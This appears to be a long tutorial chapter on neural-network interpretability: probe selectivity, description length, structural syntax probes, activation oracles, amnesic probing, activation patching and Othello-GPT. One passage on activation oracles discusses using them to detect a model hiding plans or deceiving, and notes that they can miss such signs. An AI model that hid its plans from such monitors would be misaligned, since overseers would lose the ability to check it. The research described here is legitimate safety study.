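The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, but more than 20 points better on the arbitrary ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units made it much more selective, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to limit such probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

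Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. Several earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the linear probe here was also more accurate on the first layer, with 97.2% against 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because it is closer to the input, where a probe can more easily identify the word.

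Hewitt and Liang did not conclude that everyone should use linear probes. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP got 92.3% of the real links right and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real links, so it may miss some information about syntax. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

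Researchers still use selectivity, and they now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

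However, a high score on a control task can be hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the network itself. It scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other experiments in the paper had suggested that it was unusually selective. The paper questions the assumption that a network's vectors contain no information about arbitrary tags, which would mean that the probe must have learned to predict them entirely by itself. That assumption looks doubtful, because each tag depends only on its word, and the vectors contain information about which word that is.

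### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that if probing is meant to measure how much information a network's activations contain about a property, one can work out the answer without training a probe.

They defined the amount of information as mutual information:

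I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property, such as a word's part of speech, and R is the network's representation of the word. H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, before one sees the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The argument then runs as follows:

1. As with the layers of Alain and Bengio's image classifier, processing can't add information, so the representations contain no more information about T than the sentence does. (This is the data-processing inequality.)
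2. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could work backwards from the vectors to the sentence.
3. So the representations contain no less information than the sentence either.

Asking whether BERT's vectors contain information about syntax is therefore the same as asking whether English sentences do. A probe with imperfect predictions can only underestimate the information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate and there is no reason to prefer a weak one. Pimentel and colleagues also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people who know a language have memorised much of it.

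The theorem is correct, but it doesn't make every probing result trivial. An encrypted sentence has as much information about grammar as the original for anyone with the key, but encryption doesn't sort the words into nouns and verbs. Most reversible ways of scrambling a sentence would leave no flat boundary between singular and plural nouns. So if a network's activations have such a boundary, that tells us something about the network and not just about English. The boundary is also relevant because a transformer's layers read from the residual stream by multiplying it by weights, as a linear probe does.

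Pimentel and colleagues reached a similar view. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Uncertainty about English parts of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. In labeling the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in every language, but by at most 12%. In some languages BERT did worse than fastText on parts of speech, which should be impossible in theory, since one can recover the word from BERT's vector and look up its fastText vector. This happened because the probes had not learned to do so from a limited amount of data.

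They had therefore partly measured how hard the information is to extract. They urged researchers to study this "ease of extraction" directly, but warned that it isn't simple to define. Counting a probe's layers doesn't work, for example, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

### Measuring ease by description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had a definition to offer. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, she could use its predictions to compress the labels, and the message would have length

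L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Alice needs one bit to send a label that the probe assigns a probability of 50%, and about 0.07 bits to send one that it assigns 95%. Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice also needs bits to convey it to him. If the activations represent a property in a simple way, a simple probe or a few examples will be enough, and the total number of bits will be small.

Voita and Titov measured the total in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

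L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Alice and Bob agree in advance on α, a probability distribution over possible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The first term is the number of bits needed to get from α to β, so weights that need not be precise add few bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels using a probe with weights drawn from β.

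The online code sends the labels in blocks and never sends the probe. Alice sends the first block without compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on it and use them to compress the second block, train again on both blocks, and so on:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

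An invented example shows why this handles memorisation well. Suppose Alice has to send a label, "singular" or "plural", for each of 1,000 nouns. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits. If a probe trained on the first ten nouns gives the correct label a probability of 95% for each of the others, the total is 10 + 990 × 0.074, or about 83 bits. Now suppose that the 1,000 nouns include 600 different words, and that a coin toss decides the label for each word. No code can average less than 600 bits, even if the final probe predicts all the labels perfectly. Alice can memorise labels, as Pimentel and colleagues wanted, but the bits needed to send them count towards the total.

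On ELMo, description length distinguished real tags from arbitrary ones, but accuracy did not. Voita and Titov used an MLP with two hidden layers on ELMo's input vectors, which don't depend on context. It scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the arbitrary ones, so the arbitrary tags looked better represented. But the online code was 173 kilobits long for the real tags and 302 for the arbitrary ones. On the first contextual layer, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. When they tried ten probe designs on the input vectors, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational method also removes unnecessary neurons from a probe. On the first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones.

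Code length is a good measure of how easily a probe can extract a property, but it depends on the probe's architecture and on what Alice and Bob agree beforehand. It also measures ease for a newly trained classifier, which may differ from ease for the network's own later layers.

### Syntax trees in the geometry of activations

A part of speech is a single label, and one can often guess it from the word alone. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for something much more complex, the grammatical structure of whole sentences. Linguists can draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dogs by the gate bark", one link joins "dogs" to "bark". The path from "gate" to "bark" has three links, through "by" and "dogs", even though the two words are adjacent.

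Hewitt and Manning proposed that distances between activations might match distances in the tree. The full vectors probably wouldn't match, because they hold so much besides syntax, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B that selects and rescales certain directions. The predicted distance between words i and j is then

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training fits a single B, shared by all sentences, to bring these numbers as close as possible to the number of links between the words. For a new sentence, a standard algorithm predicts a tree by joining the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance.

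With activations from BERT-large, 82.5% of the predicted links were correct, compared with 77.0% for ELMo. Linking each word to its neighbour would have got 48.9% right, and the best baseline, which passed ELMo's input vectors through an untrained network, got 59.8%. Giving the matrix B more than 64 or 128 dimensions, out of BERT-large's 1,024, didn't help.

This was the strongest early success for probing. The probe was too limited to work out the grammar by itself, as its score of 26.8% on ELMo's input vectors shows, and neither network had been trained on trees. The hypothesis was also precise enough that it could easily have been false. In a blog post relevant to our example, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt gave BERT-large four sentences with more and more nouns between the subject and the verb, and the probe still placed the subject close to the verb.

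Critics questioned how much of this was syntax and how much came from the method. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) kept the same distance formula but trained B to produce the correct tree instead of the correct distances. On multilingual BERT, this probe recovered more correct links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, and 11.1 points more in English. But on Hewitt and Manning's other measure, the correlation between predicted and true distances, the structural probe scored higher in all nine. The amount of syntax a probe finds in the same activations therefore depends on how it is trained and scored. This makes 82.5% a poor measure of how much syntax BERT encodes, though it doesn't cast doubt on the trees themselves.

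A more damaging criticism was that a probe might guess which words belong together from their meanings, as people often can. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences in which invented words, like "blickets", had replaced many of the real ones. The grammar was unchanged, but scores fell for every model. With the tree-trained probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank by 53%, and GPT-2 did worse than joining neighbouring words. BERT still led by 20.4 points with the tree-trained probe. They also pointed out that the probes may be at fault, since they had learned from ordinary sentences and could have picked up clues from meaning that the models don't need.

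Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, repeated the work on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7b and BERT-large, with 80,000 constructed sentences as well as natural ones. The probes tended to link words that were close together. When the subject was three words from its verb, accuracy was lower by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes also did badly on deeply nested structures. The predictability of the words made little difference, so unlikely combinations of real words probably reduce a probe's accuracy less than invented words do. The probes still found links far more accurately than the baselines.

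One type of sentence that structural probes got wrong was "The mouse by the cat moves", which has the same form as "The dogs by the gate bark". The noun next to the verb caused the errors, so Hewitt's four examples seem to have been too encouraging. Yet language models can usually choose the right verb despite intervening nouns, so a model may encode which noun is the subject even when a structural probe can't find the link between subject and verb.

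*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the structural probe also doesn't identify which of two linked words depends on the other or what kind of link it is. The newer Polar Probe is designed to recover both, and its accuracy declined more slowly with distance in Diego-Simón and colleagues' tests. The original method is still used. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), for example, trains a 64-dimensional structural probe on every layer.

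### Models that put activations into words

Each of these probes answers one question that a researcher chose in advance. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to read another model's activations and describe them in English. LatentQA, an early example, fine-tuned a model on activations paired with questions and written answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used a larger mix of training tasks, in the hope that one model could answer many kinds of questions.

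An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the model it will study. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains how it works. Researchers run the original model on some text and record one activation vector per token at one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt with a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and insert the recorded vectors at the placeholders. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the correct answer more likely. In terms of the earlier formula, a linear probe estimates p(y | h), where y is one of a few labels, while an oracle estimates p(y | q, h), where q can be any question and y can be any text.

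Much of the training needs no human labels. For example, the oracle can be trained to predict the text around the point where an activation came from, because researchers already have that text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a recipe for Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, in which this task made up 37.5% of the training data. Another 37.5% was about the model's user, 20% had the oracle predict the model's response, and 5% the next step of its written reasoning. Training takes fairly little compute. Training the 2025 oracles on about a million examples took 10 hours of processor time on an advanced AI chip for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

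But these oracles make it even harder to tell whether the original model or the probe did the computation. An MLP probe can memorise tags, but an oracle has already learned English grammar and a great deal about the world. Suppose it receives the activation at "gate" and answers that the subject of the sentence is plural. The original model may have computed that, or the activation may only encode that "dogs" came earlier and the oracle may have inferred the rest. An oracle can also give a plausible answer that has no basis in the activations, especially if the question suggests one. For example, if the question is why a model is hiding its plans, the oracle might describe plans that the model doesn't have.

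Researchers can check an oracle's answers by asking about facts they already know, including for models the oracle has never seen. For instance, they trained the 2025 oracles only on activations from the original models, then used them on fine-tuned versions without further training. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and keep only the answers on which enough samples agree. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a study in which this reduced hallucinations. It probably works best for random errors, because a wrong answer that the oracle gives every time would also be kept.

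Another study that paper cites tested publicly released oracles on safety tasks and found about half of their free-text answers too generic to check. An oracle's stated confidence may not help much either. In other work on language models, a model's written confidence barely predicted whether its answer was correct, and the paper found the same problem in oracles under steering.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations in words without being asked a question. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, and here the compressed form is English. Researchers can therefore measure how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, which they can't do with an oracle. A close match shows that the text as a whole contains a lot of information about the activation. It doesn't show that each sentence is true, since a false sentence might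 not affect the reconstruction, so Anthropic's warning about invented content applies even when the reconstruction is good.

Oracles can also leave out concepts that are present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from the oracle's ability to describe it, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention deception is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain no sign of it. When labelled examples can settle a question, a linear probe is easier to check. An oracle is more useful for suggesting things that nobody had thought to label, which researchers can then test by other means.

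### What a successful readout establishes

Hewitt writes in his blog post that probing replaces the question of whether a model has learned something with a substitute: "does my model encode X phenomenon in a manner extractable by my probe?" So "the model represents plurality" is short for a more specific statement, such as "a linear probe can predict from layer 12 whether a noun in an English news article is plural". The result may change with a different kind of probe, as it did when an MLP detected grammatical links that a simpler probe had missed, or with different inputs, as it did when invented words replaced real ones.

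A failed probe establishes even less. If the argument from information theory is right, the activations still contain almost everything in the sentence, and the failure shows only that one kind of probe couldn't extract the property from the available examples. A successful probe shows that the property is there in a usable form. But as Naseem (2026) also notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, it doesn't show that the model uses the property.

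## Interventions: whether the network uses what a probe finds

Suppose a network with only two activations, x₁ and x₂, sorts nouns into singular and plural. Its output depends only on x₁, but x₂ matches the correct label for 98% of nouns, so a probe trained on x₂ will be 98% accurate. Yet if a researcher set x₂ to zero for every noun, the network's answers would not change.

Selectivity and description length would not expose the problem. The probe would do well on both because x₂ encodes the label in a simple form, but neither measure depends on what the rest of the network does with x₂. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output.

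### Properties that the task does not need

Real networks also encode properties that are useless for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only the 69,652 sentence pairs, from a dataset of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. They trained comparison networks on equally large samples of the full dataset, then trained probes on both kinds of network to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

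The probes did about equally well on both. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied, while guessing would give 50%. Across four types of network and three properties (tense, and whether the subject and the object were singular), the two scores differed by at most 2.7 percentage points. The probes can't have done this by memorising words, because their test sentences used different verbs and nouns from their training sentences.

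Most of the information about tense came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When networks started from random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell to just over 60%, which was still above chance and still much the same whether or not tense had varied. The parser used to sort the sentences by tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense pairs probably got in.

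Ravichander and colleagues avoided that weakness with an artificial task, which was to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but probes could still detect it well above chance. Probes were less accurate on smaller networks, which suggests that networks carry useless information partly because they have room for it.

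### Amnesic probing

Ravichander and colleagues knew that tense was useless because they had built the dataset that way. Researchers usually have to study a finished network without knowing what its task requires. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the activations and checking whether the network gets worse at its own task. The procedure has four steps:

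1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations h.
2. Remove the probe's direction w from every activation, which for a single direction means h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w. The probe can now learn nothing from h′, since w·h′ = 0.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until a probe does at most one point better than always guessing the commonest label.
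4. Pass the result to the rest of the network and measure its performance.

The repetition matters because a network may encode a property in several directions at once. But removing many directions would damage almost any activation, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They applied both to the last layer of BERT, which correctly identified about 94% of words before any removal:

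| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

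BERT depends on part-of-speech information here, since removing it did far more harm than removing random directions. The errors were also the kind we would expect from losing that information. In a version of the test that hid the word to be predicted, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT replaced words like "and" and "of" with words like "rotate" and "say".

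Phrase boundaries behave like x₂. A probe finds them much more accurately than guessing would, at about 59%, but BERT did no worse when they were removed. This result applies only to the last layer, and earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. The result is also weaker when the word is hidden from BERT, because removing phrase ends then lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. The result for grammatical links is hard to interpret because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing random directions instead did almost as much damage.

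Amnesic probing also casts doubt on part of the pipeline hypothesis, which places simple properties in BERT's early layers. Probes could read parts of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy. But when the input included the word, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered accuracy by 41 points more than random removal did. So the layer where a property first becomes easy to read may not be the layer where the network most depends on it.

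### The philosophical case for intervention

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, argue more generally for experiments of this kind. They point out that a language model may score well on a benchmark by reproducing answers from its training data, so a good score alone doesn't show how the model produced its answers. They make a similar point about probes by imagining someone throwing block letters into a pond. The word might be recoverable from the ripples with a good enough instrument, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

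They rely on a theory of causation from the philosopher James Woodward, in which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. They also adopt three conditions for saying that an activation represents a feature. The activation must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the network must be able to get the feature wrong. Probes provide evidence only for the first condition.

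This is a good argument for intervening to test whether a network uses a property, but it is difficult to hold everything else fixed because later layers react to every change. Millière and Buckner also accept that showing a property has an effect isn't enough to understand a network as one understands a program.

### Ablation, activation patching and steering

In an ablation, a researcher runs the network normally, runs it again with one component's contribution removed, and compares the outputs. To study "The dogs by the gate", she might remove the output of one attention head and measure

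D = score("bark") − score("barks")

before and after. If D falls a lot, the network needed that head to favour the right verb. But the head might supply something that every prediction needs, so she should also check that other predictions survive. She can set the head's output to zero or to its average over many sentences. The average is often the better choice, because it removes what the head contributes about this sentence but keeps what it contributes to all of them.

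Activation patching isolates the difference between two inputs. She first runs the network on "The dogs by the gate" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "The dog by the gate", where D should be negative. Finally, she runs the second sentence again but replaces one activation with the saved one, and calculates

share restored = (D_patched − D_dog) / (D_dogs − D_dog)

Suppose D is 3 for "dogs" and −3 for "dog", and patching one head's output at "gate" raises D from −3 to 0. The share restored is then one half. Since the sentences differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, the head's output must depend on that difference and affect the choice of verb. She can repeat this for every head and position to map where the information travels.

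To steer the network, she adds a steering vector v to an activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here v might be the difference between the average plural and average singular activation, and α sets the strength. If the network's prediction changes from "barks" to "bark" as α increases, the direction can control the verb. This doesn't prove that the network uses the direction when nobody is steering it.

An intervention is more convincing if it tests a specific prediction. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues that tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers edited the activation at a hidden verb to indicate that the verb was either inside or outside the clause. If BERT uses these boundaries, one edit should cause more agreement errors and the other should cause fewer. General damage to the network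 could explain more errors after both edits, but not fewer after one.

All these methods can support a causal claim about a direction or a component, and so reach the second rung of the ladder. But a researcher who has found the head that carries "plural" to "gate" still doesn't know how the head picks out "dogs".

### Othello-GPT

Researchers have used both probing and reverse engineering on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

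Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

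They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. MLP probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

To test whether the network used this board, they chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different colour there:

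x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's answer is from the board they wanted. They made this change at the latest move, in one layer after another. Then they compared the network's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, and counted the wrong moves and the missing ones. Editing cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. The network can't have memorised moves for such boards, so this is strong evidence that it works out its moves from the board.

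However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by labelling discs "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) instead of black and white. A linear probe then got 99.6% of squares right. The linear probes for colour had failed because the network's directions for black and white swap every turn, which a linear probe can't follow.

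They could also edit the board just by adding a probe direction to the residual stream at each layer:

| Probe | Squares wrong at best layer | Move errors after changing a disc's colour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | Not tested |
| MLP, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 0.12 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.4% | 0.10 |

A disc keeps its first colour until someone traps it, so some of the board is easy to predict without following the captures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared probes with a baseline board on which discs never change colour. It found that the evidence for an internal board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

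The linear result also gave reverse engineers a starting point, because they could work out which components had contributed to a direction in the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues used the weights to recover a small piece of the algorithm, the part that computes whether a square is empty. Heads in the first layer copy information about each move to later positions, and what they write for a move points almost directly away from the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite). The probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after these heads, before any MLP had run.

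Captures are harder to explain, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to update the board after each one. Later researchers argued that instead of replaying the game, the network relies on many rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from an early layer. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong, because a line of occupied squares isn't always a capture, and other neurons then have to outweigh it. The evidence doesn't rule out a shorter algorithm alongside such rules.

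Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees predicted activations well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, where much of the computation of legal moves happens. The researchers then tested whether the neurons do what the trees describe. A move to H3, for example, might be legal because of a diagonal line or because of a row. They ablated the neurons for one such pattern and compared positions that had the pattern with positions where the move was legal for another reason. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the pattern and 0.76% of the others.

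The tenfold difference supports the trees, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it. Nanda and colleagues also saw signs of several mechanisms. From about mid-game, the network often identified the correct legal moves before the layer where the probe could first read the whole board. But edits to the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit.

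Probing showed what to look for in Othello-GPT, editing showed that the network used it, and reverse engineering has explained some of how the network computes it. These findings may not apply to a network trained on different games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found a version trained on championship games could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones in the version trained on random games, but they left it to later work to test whether the probes' directions affect its play.

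### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can create an activation that the network never produces by itself. If a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes information but also gives the later layers a value they never normally receive, so their response may be poor evidence of how they normally work. Adding a large steering vector has the same problem. Patching is safer because the saved activation comes from a real input, but its combination with the other activations may still be new.

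Researchers can reduce the risk by using average values, small changes and controls such as Elazar and colleagues' random directions. They can also check that the output changes as they predicted. Li and colleagues deliberately used impossible boards unlike anything in training, yet the network chose moves that would have been legal on them. Edits that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce that result.

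Edits can also reveal things that comparing probes would miss. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one version of Othello's rules. The probe directions for two versions were sometimes only moderately similar, but the classic game's directions could edit boards in the other version about as well as that version's own. *MetaOthello* made these edits in every layer, and warns that this may be more than necessary.

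### Self-repair

Researchers usually edit many layers because later layers can undo a change to an earlier one. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc on C4 at layer 5, but the probe on layer 6 showed the original colour again. The change lasted only after they repeated it in further layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predicted moves changed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover most of it.

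These are examples of self-repair, also called the Hydra effect, which can happen without any part of the network detecting the damage. Li and colleagues changed the activations only at the latest move, so attention heads in later layers could still gather the original information from earlier moves. In BERT, the procedure removed only the information a linear probe could read, so later layers could have rebuilt it from a nonlinear form.

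Because of self-repair, an ablation that has little effect is only weak evidence that a network doesn't use what was removed. Setting x₂ to zero in the opening example was conclusive only because the whole network was visible. In a large network, researchers can hold later components at their original activations to measure only the ablation's direct effect, or they can repeat the intervention in later layers. The first method leaves out indirect effects that may matter, and the second makes unnatural activations more likely.

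### The subspace illusion

Patching a direction can even change the output when the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. To see how it works, add a third activation, x₃, to the opening example. For simplicity, let x₁ and x₂ both be 1 for every plural noun and −1 for every singular one, and let x₃ always be zero. The output is

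x₁ + 2x₃

and the network answers "plural" if this is positive. A singular noun gives the activations (−1, −1, 0) and a plural noun gives (1, 1, 0).

Now suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between x₂ and x₃ from the plural run into the singular one. The two runs differ along this direction only because of x₂, but moving the activations along it changes x₃ too. The result is (−1, 0, 1), the output rises from −1 to 1, and the network answers "plural". The direction combines an activation that the output ignores with a pathway that is normally dormant, so the researcher could mistake it for the network's plural direction.

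She can detect this by patching x₂ and x₃ together, which gives (−1, 1, 0) and leaves the output at −1. A direction is suspicious if patching it has a large effect but patching the larger space that contains it has none. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in a real language model, GPT-2 Small, using a method that searches for the direction with the greatest effect. Much of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that later layers couldn't read.

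Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion was so broad that it would also reject explanations most people would consider good. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. A direction can be genuine even if part of it has no effect, because a network may spread a feature over several activations while later weights use only some of them.

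The reply weakens the general test for illusions, but the three-number example still holds, so a successful patch along one direction can't by itself prove that the network normally uses that direction. The risk of an illusion is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most. Nanda and colleagues chose their Othello directions because those directions predicted the board, before testing any effect on the moves. A dormant pathway could still have contributed to their edits, but it would have had to produce the right set of legal moves on a thousand different boards.

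## Small networks whose algorithm has been recovered

For a few very small networks, researchers have gone beyond showing what a network uses and recovered what they take to be its whole algorithm. The best-known example is a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered it by hand in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

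This kind of addition, called modular addition, works like a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In the network's version, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and the divisor is 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network reads "a b =" and has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Memorised answers can't explain success on new pairs, so the network must have learned some rule.

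### Addition on a circle

The rule uses circles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/p, where p is the number we divide by. The network's table of vectors turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once, in order, and with k = 2 they go round twice.

To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. It does this with the standard trigonometric identities:

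cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It needs no separate step to find the remainder, because going right round the circle leads back to the same point. Finally, it compares the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. As p is prime, that happens here only when c is the remainder of a + b. The network does this for several values of k and adds up the results, so the score for c is

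score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where αₖ is the strength of each frequency. The first step only looks up numbers in a table, and the last only multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds them. The middle step is harder, because it multiplies one activation by another. The attention heads and neurons do this between them.

We can work through a small case by hand. Let p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so the correct answer is 1. With k = 1, each step round the circle is 51.4°. The number 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The identities combine these into (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 1. The scores are:

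| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to pick the correct answer, but adding the second widens that answer's lead over the closest wrong answers from 0.38 to 1.60. The lead matters more when p = 113. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number up would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The real network uses five frequencies. If they all had the same strength, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

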